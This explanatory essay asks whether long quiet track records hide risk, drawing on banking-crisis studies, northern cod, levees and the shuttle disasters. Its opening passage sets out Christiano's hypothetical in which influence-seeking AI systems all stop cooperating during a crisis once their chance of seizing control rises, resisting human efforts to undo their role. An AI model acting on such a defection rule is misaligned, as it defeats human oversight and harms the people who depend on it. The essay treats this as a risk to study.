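Eventually people depend on automated systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed at once. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano compared the systems to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the world's work and do not want humans to undo the change. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failures disrupt other systems, which soon face conditions their training did not cover. Some merely break down, but influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they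 now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the crisis.

In the decision model, the systems could all turn at the same moment without conspiring. Suppose each has a 5% chance of succeeding if it turns while everything else is working, and a 40% chance once many other systems have failed. If each turns when its chance reaches 20%, as in the starting case, they all comply until the crisis and then all stop. The leveraged funds in Thurner and colleagues' simulation also moved together without planning to.

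Christiano acknowledges any precise account of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true, and he gives no probability for this one. But if failures can be this closely linked, people may overcount their evidence, as they did with American banks before 2007. A thousand systems that run for ten years without a serious failure look like 10,000 trials, but if the danger is that they all fail together, there have been only ten trials. Even if the risk of a joint failure were 26% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of ten clean years.

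## Does low volatility predict financial crises?

No automated economy has collapsed yet, so nobody can test Christiano's story against past cases, but economists who suspect that calm leads to banking crises can study past crises. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) collected stock market records from 60 countries to see how volatile markets were before banking crises.

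The British and American records begin in 1800, most of the others begin in the twentieth century, and almost all run to 2010. The crisis dates come from a database by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which lists 259 banking crises in these countries. Only 111 of them appear in the paper's list of crises with a volatility reading for the preceding five years. Many of those 111 came in clusters, including 15 in 2007–2009, so they are not independent.

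### Measuring unusual calm

The same level of volatility can be low for one country and high for another. Volatility averaged about 23% a year in the emerging markets and 16% in the developed ones, and within each country it drifted up and down over decades. Danielsson and colleagues therefore compared each country's volatility with its own trend.

They first calculated each year's volatility as the standard deviation of 12 monthly inflation-adjusted stock returns. Each year ran from July to June, which left a six-month gap before the year in which a crisis might begin. They then estimated the trend in volatility with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which fits a smooth line close to the data. For each year they used only the data available by then, because an investor in 1925 could not have known what would count as normal in 1950.

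Finally, they split the gap between volatility and its trend into two variables, one for years above trend and one for years below, and averaged each over five years. If a country's volatility was 3, 2, 4 and 1 percentage points below trend in four years and above trend in the fifth, its low-volatility score is the average of −3, −2, −4, −1 and 0, which is −2.

### What five quiet years add to the risk

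Higher levels of volatility were associated with more crises, but this link disappeared after controlling for inflation, income per head, changes in government debt, political competition and recent crises. Unusually low volatility was still associated with more crises after these controls. For each percentage point that volatility averaged below trend over five years, the chance of a crisis starting in the next year was 1.01 percentage points higher.

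That is a large effect, because the average country had only about a 3% chance of a crisis in any year. Starting from 3%, the estimate implies these risks:

| Average gap below trend over five years | Chance of a crisis beginning in the next year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 1 point | 4.0% |
| 2 points | 5.4% |
| 3 points | 7.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the estimated effect is wide. For a gap of 3 points, it implies an annual crisis risk of about 4% to 13%. Even at 13%, a country would probably not have a crisis that year.

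The increase also depended on how long the calm had lasted. It was 0.64 per point when the researchers looked back one year, 1.01 for five years and 0.84 for ten, and at eleven years it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people need several years of calm before they change their expectations, and that after about a decade they see the calm as normal and stop taking extra risks because of it.

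Danielsson and colleagues also looked for the steps between low volatility and crises. Using credit data for 37 countries since the 1960s and data on financial firms' leverage for 31 countries since the 1980s, they found that long periods of low volatility preceded unusually high credit and leverage. This fits the theory that low measured risk encourages borrowing, but the leverage result is based on only 118 observations.

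### Weak points in the result

The researchers conclude that low volatility predicts crises and that the evidence that high volatility does so is weak. But the estimated effect was 0.66 for a point of volatility above trend and 1.01 for a point below, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. Both effects were significant in the data since 1946. The results are therefore also compatible with a simpler claim, that crises tend to follow unusually high or unusually low volatility.

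The pattern in the paper's list of crises is less striking than its headline result. The researchers grouped the crises into 48 episodes, counting the Great Depression, for example, as one. In the five years before an episode, volatility averaged 0.53 points below trend, which is barely significant at the 5% level. It was below trend before 27 episodes and above trend before 21. The average also depends on six extreme cases. Without three crises in Argentina and one each in Peru, Indonesia and Mexico, average volatility would be slightly above trend.

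Unlike the main analysis, these averages do not account for other conditions at the time. The six extreme cases cannot explain the whole result, because the effect in the main analysis was larger when limited to developed countries (1.40 points for each point below trend), where none of the six happened.

Danielsson and colleagues repeated the main analysis in 16 other ways, with different measures of volatility, control variables and crisis dates. Low volatility remained significant in all of them, but the size of its estimated coefficient was less stable. The main analysis used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which the economist James Hamilton had argued nobody should use. When the researchers replaced it with Hamilton's preferred method, the coefficient fell to a tenth of its original size.

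### Scoring an alarm

A variable can have a statistically significant link to crises and still be a poor warning signal. To judge low volatility as a signal, a regulator has to choose how low it must fall to trigger a warning. If even slight calm triggers one, the regulator will catch nearly every crisis but also get false warnings in most ordinary years. A threshold strict enough to make false warnings rare will miss many crises.

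Economists often compare indicators by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on any one alarm threshold. The curve plots the share of crises caught against the share of ordinary years with a false alarm, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen crisis year has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen ordinary year. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect indicator scores 100%.

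Low volatility scored 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 80%. A model based on the growth of bank lending scored 72% in *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (Schularick and Taylor, 2012), which also looked informally at new prostate cancer tests and found scores of about 75%. Danielsson and colleagues then tried low volatility on Schularick and Taylor's countries and crisis dates. It scored 80% alone and 85% combined with credit growth, so the two indicators seem to contain partly different information.

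These scores may overstate how well an indicator predicts crises. Crises come in waves, and Schularick and Taylor's score rose to 95% when they added effects for years that were bad everywhere, which nobody could know in advance. The main regressions by Danielsson and colleagues include a separate effect for each decade. If the model behind the 76% kept those effects, part of its score reflects which decades were bad. A stricter test uses only earlier data to predict later crises. In such a test on crises after 1983, Schularick and Taylor's score fell from 76% to 65%. Danielsson and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the years after 1980 and found that low volatility also had some predictive power.

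### Why most alarms would be false

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how rare crises are. According to Danielsson and colleagues, a typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a banking crisis about once every 37 years. Suppose an alarm catches 70% of crises and sounds falsely in 30% of other years. These rates are illustrative and do not come from the study, but an indicator with an AUROC of about 77% could plausibly have them. Over 370 years, the regulator would see:

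| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in which a crisis begins | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Other years | 108 | 252 | 360 |

Only 7 of the 115 alarms, or about 6%, would come before a crisis. An alarm is still informative because it raises the estimated risk of a crisis from 2.7% to 6%, while a year without an alarm lowers it to 1.2%. But a regulator who tightened lending rules at every alarm would do so in almost a third of all years, nearly always when no crisis was coming.

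A better indicator would still give mostly false alarms. With an AUROC of 85%, it might catch 77% of crises and sound falsely in 23% of other years, and about 8% of its alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold would raise that share more. If the regulator kept the original indicator and allowed false alarms in only 5% of ordinary years, about 13% of the alarms would be correct, but the alarm would miss more than two-thirds of crises.

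Some false alarms may only be early. If the original rates applied to crises within three years instead of one, about 17% of alarms would be correct. That could justify minor precautions, such as asking banks for more detailed accounts of their borrowing, but hardly measures that would cause a recession.

### Periods without the pattern

Danielsson and colleagues found no significant link between volatility and banking crises from 1800 to 1913. The estimate for low volatility had the opposite sign, though it was very imprecise. They explain that stock markets then played a small part in the economy, most banks were partnerships, and crises had more to do with farming and commodity prices. This explanation is plausible, but the early records still do not support the theory. About three-quarters of the observations in the main analysis date from 1946 or later, so the evidence is more recent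 than "211 years" suggests.

The link between low volatility and crises was also missing in 24 OECD countries between 1967 and 2006, whichever of two lists of crises the researchers used. They point out that more than half of these countries had no crisis in the period, so there was little to detect, and that the link reappeared when they used the full record from 1800 to 2010 for the same countries. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Still, a regulator in a rich country who tested the idea on those forty years of data at the end of 2006, just before the worst crisis since the 1930s, would have found no reason to worry about calm.

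The results depend more on the period studied than on the list of crises used, although the lists differ. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) note in *Predictable Financial Crises* that Reinhart and Rogoff record British crises in 1984 and 1995 that a newer database leaves out. The 1995 entry is for the collapse of Barings, a single merchant bank. Even so, the estimate hardly changed when Danielsson and colleagues merged Reinhart and Rogoff's list with four others.

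*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) extends its list of crises to 2025, fifteen years beyond the end of the original study, which allows a fresh test. A crisis must involve both serious financial distress and substantial intervention by the authorities, so the failure of one small bank would not count.

### Credit was not calm

If calm encourages borrowing, the borrowing itself should give a warning, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on volatility.

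Schularick and Taylor studied bank lending in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008. In a calculation that did not include stock volatility, they found that when inflation-adjusted lending growth over five years was one standard deviation higher (about 7 percentage points a year), the chance of a crisis was 2.8 percentage points higher. The average chance was just under 4%.

They also found that the growth of broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits) became a worse predictor of crises after the Second World War. Before the war, it predicted them almost as well as the growth of lending did. Afterward, banks increasingly funded their loans in other ways, so lending grew much faster than money. The AUROC for broad money fell from 74% to 66%, while lending's fell only from 77% to 72%. A central bank that kept relying on money growth because it had worked for seventy years would have missed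 much of the build-up in debt.

Greenwood and colleagues got better predictions by combining credit with prices. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and defined separate danger zones, which they call "R-zones", for businesses and households. A country enters the household zone when household debt has risen by at least 7.6% of GDP over three years and house prices have risen by roughly 13% or more after inflation. The business zone uses business debt and share prices.

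| Situation | Chance of a crisis within three years |
|---|---|
| Neither credit nor prices growing fast | about 7% |
| Household zone | 37% |
| Business zone | 45% |

An alarm that is right about 40% of the time is much more useful than one that is right 17% of the time. It also leaves time to act, since the chance of a crisis in the first year is only 13–14%. But it misses many crises, since 36% of those in the sample had no reading in either zone in the three years before they began. Some of these crises spread from abroad. Germany was far from either zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries were in one, and Germany had a crisis in 2008.

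The thresholds for "unusually fast" come from the whole sample, including years a regulator could not have seen at the time. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with thresholds based only on earlier data, and separately with data that ended before the 2008 crisis. Both checks gave similar results.

Individual banks also change before they fail. *Failing Banks* (2025) reports that their solvency worsens, they rely more on expensive and unstable funding, and their assets grow quickly and then shrink over about a decade. Banks with the fastest or slowest asset growth over three years were more likely to fail in the next three. The slow-growing banks probably failed more often because their business was already in decline.

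### When losses fade quickly

Volatility is a crude measure of calm because it also rises and falls with economic uncertainty unrelated to banks. In *Tackling the Volatility Paradox*, Kubitza (2024) tried to isolate the part relevant to financial crises with a measure called spillover persistence, which estimates how long the financial system remains at higher risk of large losses after one institution suffers one. Kubitza calculated it from the share prices of more than 1,000 banks, insurers and other financial firms in over 25 countries between 1985 and 2017. On average, the extra risk lasted about a month.

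Kubitza used Hurricane Katrina to check that the measure responds to forced sales. After the storm hit the United States in August 2005, insurers with customers in the affected area had to sell large amounts of assets to pay claims. Persistence rose more for those insurers than for others.

Persistence was short in the early stages of stock market bubbles and longer around the time they burst. When persistence was one standard deviation shorter than usual, a later banking crisis was 3.3 percentage points more likely, compared with an average likelihood of 19.4% in the sample. This supports the volatility paradox, in that people may be taking more risk when a system recovers easily from losses. However, the measured link to leverage was very small. When persistence was one standard deviation shorter, leverage was only 0.03 standard deviations higher a year later.

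When Kubitza built the same measure from two common risk indicators that rise and fall automatically with volatility, it was no longer linked to later crises. Kubitza concludes that volatility is not necessarily a reliable sign of fragility, and cites Danielsson and colleagues' finding that both unusually high and unusually low volatility precede crises.

Slowing-down theory predicts slower recovery before a collapse, but Kubitza's results suggest that in finance this slowing appears only near the crash. While the danger is building up, losses fade quickly, which makes the system look healthy. A warning based on slower recovery would therefore probably come late.

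### Calm before 2008

In the 90 days to 2 January 2007, the volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 7.1%. The Office of Financial Research's *The Volatility Paradox* (2017) ranks this among the calmest periods in 90 years. The VIX, the best-known forecast of volatility, measures the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days. Between August and November 2008, actual volatility was often far above what the VIX had implied a month earlier.

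Other indicators had been changing for years. Loans to investors for buying shares grew relative to the value of the stock market from 2002 to 2007. The United States was in the household danger zone, as Greenwood and colleagues define it, throughout 2002–2006. They estimate that, after allowing for credit booms abroad, the chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006.

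Economists produced these estimates after the crisis. In *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (2018), a summary of their work, Danielsson and colleagues warn that it is easy to find an indicator that would have predicted one known event. Greenwood and colleagues' method also works on earlier crises, which is better evidence.

The year 2007 is a poor guide on its own. American volatility was even lower in April 1964 and May 1995, yet the next American banking crises in Danielsson and colleagues' list came about 20 and 12 years later.

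### The warning of 2017

In August 2017 the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, asked whether the recent calm in markets was dangerous. The S&P 500's volatility had fallen to 6.5% in May, and the office found signs that investors were responding to the calm. Among hedge funds that bet on interest rates, currencies and small price differences, the most indebted tenth had leverage of about 15. Speculators had placed record bets that volatility would stay low. The largest American banks reported much lower value-at-risk than in 2010, although their trading portfolios were almost the same size.

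The office wrote that volatility alone is not a good indicator of coming stress and that it lacked the data for a firm conclusion. In November 2017, *The Low Volatility Puzzle*, a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, was more sceptical. It found the evidence of complacency mixed and raised the possibility that volatility had been abnormally high in the past, in which case 2017 was closer to normal. This is a problem for any test of unusual calm, because the result depends on the trend the analyst chooses.

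Volatility jumped in the first week of February 2018. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, partly blamed funds that aim to keep their volatility constant and therefore have to sell when markets become more volatile. In *Monitoring volatility in financial markets* (2018), it said these funds held fairly little money but were numerous enough to drive such spikes. The Treasury office had warned about this type of fund six months earlier.

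No banking crisis followed that year, and the American bank runs of March 2023 came almost six years after the 2017 low. But the office had mostly described how forced selling could make a shock worse, and the events of February 2018 fit that description. Its warning would count as a false alarm only if it were judged by banking crises alone.

### A record low in August 2026

On 28 August 2026, the NYU Stern Volatility and Risk Institute's *Measured Risk vs. Real-World Risk* (2026) reported that the model on its V-Lab website put the probability of a systemic financial crisis at 1.0%, the lowest since the series began in 2015. The model's estimate of American financial firms' capital shortfall in a severe downturn was also low, and their estimated cushion against losses was a record high.

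The institute warned its readers not to take much comfort from this. All these measures depend on market prices, including financial firms' share prices, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. When share prices rise, firms appear to have more capital, and the estimated chance of a crisis falls. The measures cannot detect a risk that investors have not yet priced in, such as borrowing for AI data centres that does not appear on public balance sheets. Hedge funds' leverage, which the Federal Reserve had found near a record high in May, is less reassuring.

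However, the S&P 500's volatility was 11.7%, close to the middle of its range since 2015, so this was not a clear case of unusual calm. Because Danielsson and colleagues' theory concerns years of volatility well below trend, it did not obviously predict trouble.

Share prices fell sharply in November. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% on 5 November, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 20 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.3%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) describes a 14% fall in the chipmaker Nvidia that day, after reports that regulators were examining its accounts. The S&P 500 closed at 6,910, more than 10% below its peak, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates at its 8–9 December meeting.

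The institute had named a ten-year government bond yield above 5% as one of three events that could upset investors, and the yield closed at 5.05% the day before the Nasdaq fell. The warning was reasonable, but it came from people thinking about causes, at a time when the model's figure was most reassuring.

The sell-off does not show that the model was wrong. Shareholders lost a lot of money, but a fall in share prices is not a banking crisis unless it leaves banks unable to pay their debts or keep lending.

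A year without a crisis would be weak evidence about whether 1.0% was the right figure. Suppose one analyst believes the yearly chance is 1% and another believes it is 5%. Such a year would favour the first estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. It would take around 56 years without a crisis for the ratio to reach 10, whereas a crisis next year would favour the second estimate by five to one.

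## Collapses outside finance that steady figures did not show

In the 1980s, Canadian scientists could measure cod stocks by the weight of fish a trawler caught per hour of fishing. This catch rate held up until shortly before the government had to close the fishery. It had seemed a much more direct measure than market volatility, which is only an indirect sign of trouble in banks, because trawlers should catch less per hour when there are fewer cod.

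### Northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, puts the average catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year. Powerful trawlers, mostly European, raised it to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock crashed. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and the stock began to recover. Between 1982 and 1990 the annual catch stayed between 219,000 and 269,000 tonnes.

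The government wanted fishermen to take about 16% of the catchable stock each year, so its scientists had to estimate how large the stock was. They used surveys, in which research vessels trawled at randomly chosen places, and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. As the Northern Cod Review Panel later explained, scientists who use catch rates this way usually assume that they are proportional to the size of the stock. A more general formula is

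catch rate = q × Nᵇ,

where N is the number of fish and q measures how good the boats are at catching them. If b is 1, catch rate and stock fall together. If b is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability.

| Fish left | Catch rate if b = 1 | Catch rate if b = 0.7 | Catch rate if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 62 | 71 |
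| 25 | 25 | 38 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 32 |

Suppose b is 0.5 and the stock falls from 100 to 25. The catch rate halves, so a manager who assumes b is 1 thinks 50 fish are left and sets a quota of 8. That quota is 16% of 50 but 32% of the real stock. If better nets and fish-finders double q over the same period, the catch rate does not fall. The manager then keeps the quota at 16, and the boats take 64% of the fish.

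Catch rates can hold up while a fish stock declines because trawler captains seek out dense patches of fish. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, by the biologist Jeffrey Hutchings, examined research surveys from 1981 to 1992. Over those years, the share of survey tows that caught less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76% to 97%, and the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. The share above 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. Dense patches were about as common as before, though cod had become scarcer elsewhere.

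### What the surveys showed

Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that the commercial data had made the stock appear to triple between 1978 and 1988, whereas the research surveys suggested that it had hardly changed. In several years the scientists averaged the two results. One of their colleagues criticised the catch rates in an internal paper in 1986 and concluded that assessments had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s. Inshore fishermen, who worked from small boats, were also becoming more sceptical.

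However, the surveys could mislead too. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, defended their fellow government scientists and blamed the inflated 1987 estimate mainly on one freak survey in 1986, which showed a sudden jump in cod when catch rates had barely moved. They also thought the inshore fishermen got too much credit. Inshore catches had dropped in the early 1980s because few cod were born in 1976 and 1977, although the whole stock was growing. Inshore catches then recovered, and in 1990 they were as high as at any time since Canada took control.

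The two sides also disagree about the value of b in the formula. Hutchings and Myers put it at 0.4 to 0.5, but Murphy and Shelton found no good evidence that it was below 1. In their view, catch rates followed the stock reasonably well until about 1988, then stayed high for a few years while it shrank. Shelton later concluded in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but that assuming proportionality was not a significant factor in the collapse. Northern cod is therefore a less certain example of hyperstability than textbooks suggest, though both sides accept that catch rates misled scientists in the last years before the closure.

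In late 1988, a new method and two more years of data showed that fishing had been killing cod at at least twice the intended rate since 1977. In January 1989, government scientists advised cutting the quota from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, which he said would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". He also appointed a review panel, whose chairman, Harris, wrote in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (1990) that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals". The panel estimated that fishing was killing roughly a third of the catchable cod each year and urged the government to halve that rate as soon as it could. Even so, it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. The government accepted most of the report but refused to cut the 1990 quota further.

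In 1992, scientists estimated the spawning stock of northern cod (the fish old enough to breed) at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, compared with about 400,000 four years earlier. The Canadian government banned commercial fishing of northern cod that July. The fishery had supported about 31,000 jobs.

Following the 1989 advice might not have prevented the collapse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose steeply in 1992–94. At the estimated peak rate, about 92% of the older fish would have died in a year. The sea was unusually cold, and the stock of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Cod also moved. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) found that every index of abundance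 rose in the south in the early 1990s while cod were declining in the north. Lighter fishing would have left more cod to survive the bad years, but catch statistics could not have predicted when those years would come.

### Cod fishing since the ban

The ban lasted 32 years, although the government allowed some small inshore fisheries during most of that time. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, then raised the quota to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. The 2026 assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 284,000 in 2022, and gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "Healthy Zone", the best of three official categories.

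The category depends on a threshold that scientists calculate from a model of how large the stock could be, and they have repeatedly lowered that threshold. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve by more than its gain in weight would justify. The scientists also left out tagging data from 2020 onwards because it conflicted with the survey and catch data. The tagging data had suggested lighter fishing, so leaving it out probably didn't make the stock look healthier, but nobody yet knows why fishermen are returning so few tags.

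The conservation group Oceans North (2026) wanted to keep the total catch at the previous year's limit of 42,867 tonnes. It objected that nobody fully monitors recreational fishing, which the government had just extended to seven days a week. The official projections give a 36% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if the catch stays at the old limit, and a 44% chance if the catch rises by 50%, slightly less than the increase the government chose.

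The cod largely recovered, but this took more than thirty years. The reported catch in 2025 was about 28,000 tonnes, roughly a tenth of the mid-1980s level, and by then many people who had lived off cod had found other work or left. Another Canadian cod stock, off south-western Nova Scotia, is still at only 24% of the limit below which it is considered critical (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026).

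### Building behind levees

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off low-lying land. A town behind a new levee really does flood less often, so its good record is accurate, unlike the trawlers' catch rates. But people respond by building more on the protected land, so a flood that gets past the levee does more damage. The geographer Gilbert White described this problem in 1945, and researchers now call it the levee effect or the safe-development paradox.

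Suppose a town has 100 houses. An ordinary flood comes about once in ten years and does $50,000 of damage to each house, and a severe flood comes about once in a hundred years and does $200,000 of damage to each. A new levee holds back the ordinary floods but not the severe ones.

| | Houses | Cost of an ordinary flood | Cost of a severe flood | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | $5 million | $20 million | $0.7 million |
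| Levee, no new building | 100 | None | $20 million | $0.2 million |
| Levee, moderate growth | 350 | None | $70 million | $0.7 million |
| Levee, rapid growth | 1,000 | None | $200 million | $2 million |

Once the town has 350 houses, its average losses are back where they started, but they now come all at once. The town also has a 74% chance of no flood damage in the first thirty years. This is the closest of the three cases to leverage, because the protection itself leads people to take on more exposure. The town could still reasonably decide that 1,000 houses are useful enough to the people who live in them to justify $2 million a year in expected damage.

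To measure how much levees encourage building, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levee systems with about seventy years of annual land-use data. They aligned the levees by year of construction and compared the growth of built-up land on the protected floodplain with growth in the surrounding county. After construction, urban growth sped up by 62% on the protected land and by 29% in the counties. The comparison only partly separates the levee's effect from general growth, because officials may choose to build levees where they expect a town to expand. The study did not measure flood damage. Ding and colleagues also found signs that regulation has reversed the effect in recent decades.

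According to estimates in UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, levees in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them. Someone who looked only at the total would see a clear success and miss the increased risk to those homes.

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved a system of levees and floodwalls for the city. Raymond Burby reported in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that the Army's engineers expected 79% of the project's benefits to come from new development. When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, several floodwalls gave way before the water reached the height they were meant to withstand, and about 80% of the city flooded. The storm killed nearly 1,400 people, according to the National Hurricane Center's revised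 count.

Officials could easily have found a better indicator than the number of dry years by counting the people and buildings behind the walls and estimating how deep the water would be if a wall failed. Emergency planners did something close to this in July 2004, in an exercise that imagined a slow-moving hurricane flooding New Orleans. They expected a disaster but had little time to strengthen the defences. The city could rebuild its houses and walls afterwards, but many residents never returned.

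Firefighting may have a similar effect. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a rule that crews should control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. American agencies still put out about 97% of wildfires before they become large. In dry pine forests, frequent small fires used to burn off dead needles and young trees, which now build up and feed the few fires that escape. Putting out fires there increases the hazard itself, whereas a levee changes how much lies in a flood's path.

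Ecologists disagree about how widely this applies. William Baker and others argue that severe fires were common even in dry forests before firefighting began. Keala Hagmann and colleagues rejected that view in a large 2021 review. High mountain forests that naturally burned only once in a century or more have changed much less. Warming is also a cause, along with fuel. John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated in 2016 that human-caused warming had nearly doubled the area of forest burned in the western United States since 1984.

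### O-rings on the Space Shuttle

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. The designers intended that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it eroded one on the second flight, in November 1981. Engineers recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, and on seven of those flights they found erosion or soot in the joints between segments. After a flight in April 1985, they found worse damage in a different joint, near the nozzle, where gas had burned through the main ring and damaged the backup. NASA then made the problem a formal obstacle to launching, but the responsible manager waived it before each later flight.

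In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. When they first found erosion, they treated it as a fault and investigated it. They calculated that the ring had enough material left, classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and flew again. After that, similar damage was within what they expected. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision made the next one easier. She rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

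NASA treated the crews' safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, objected that some people at NASA described an O-ring eroded a third of the way through as having a safety factor of three. Engineers normally use that term for a part that can take three times the expected load without damage. Feynman also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The flight record could not establish which estimate was right, because 24 safe returns in a row are compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight.

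A better indicator existed in the temperature records. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. They suspected that cold rubber would seal too slowly. During the discussion, people compared the temperatures of the flights that had been damaged. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage:

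| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Flights with damage between segments |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after NASA challenged the engineers' advice not to launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

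In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data from before the Challenger accident to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. That is a very high risk, but if the estimate was about right, Challenger would probably have returned safely. NASA could then have cited the flight as a successful cold launch the next time an engineer objected.

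### Foam strikes on Columbia

NASA redesigned the joints, and the shuttle flew safely 87 times in a row. During those years, pieces of insulating foam kept falling off the external fuel tank and hitting the shuttle, which the design requirements did not allow either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Shuttles returned with dented heat-resistant tiles, workers repaired them, and NASA came to regard foam mainly as a maintenance problem.

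In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off near the front of a space shuttle's external fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. The same part of the tank had lost foam on at least five earlier flights. NASA assigned someone to look into it but kept launching shuttles. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam about the size of a suitcase came off the same area and struck the edge of Columbia's left wing. Engineers who saw the film asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided they did not need any. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned through the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

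Vaughan helped the board investigate, and the board's report devotes a chapter to the parallels with Challenger. People had studied the earlier accident closely but had mostly applied its lesson to O-rings. The count of safe returns did not help in either case because it did not measure how close the damage had come to being fatal.

Engineers could have tested the danger from foam directly. In July 2003, investigators fired a piece of foam weighing about 1.7 pounds at a wing panel at more than 500 miles an hour, and it made a hole roughly 16 inches across. Nobody had run such a test in the previous twenty-two years of flights. The loss became irreversible only when Columbia began its return. The board judged that if managers had discovered the hole early in the mission, NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle, Atlantis, which it was already preparing for launch.

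### Collapses after calm and the missing cases

The cod, New Orleans and shuttle cases are well known because they ended in disaster, so they have the same selection bias as historical tests of warning signals. They show that calm can come before a collapse, but not how often it does.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems have good records and 100 have had visible trouble. If 1% of the calm systems and 10% of the troubled ones collapse, nine calm systems and ten troubled ones will collapse. Someone who read only the accident reports would find that almost half of the collapses came after a good record and might conclude that calm was no sign of safety, although the calm systems were a tenth as likely to collapse. Leaving out the systems that never collapsed can therefore make calm look more dangerous than it is. The people who discussed the O-rings made a similar mistake, but theirs hid a danger,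 because they compared only the damaged flights and left out the flights without damage.

*Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* (Shelton Harley, Ransom Myers and Alistair Dunn, 2001) provides a broader sample for fisheries. It compared commercial catch rates with research surveys in 297 data series that were not selected for collapse. Hyperstability was common, with an average b of between 0.64 and 0.75 in the groups analysed most closely. At a b of 0.7, a stock that has lost three-quarters of its fish still has 38% of its original catch rate. The catch rate greatly understates the loss, but a manager who saw it fall by 62% would still know that something was wrong.

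## Do AI systems give warning before they fail?

A fisheries manager whose catch rate overstates the stock can still see a decline. To have a similar advantage, people who test AI models would need new abilities and faults to appear gradually, so that testing one model gave some warning of what the next might do. They would also need models to behave in real use much as they do in tests.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

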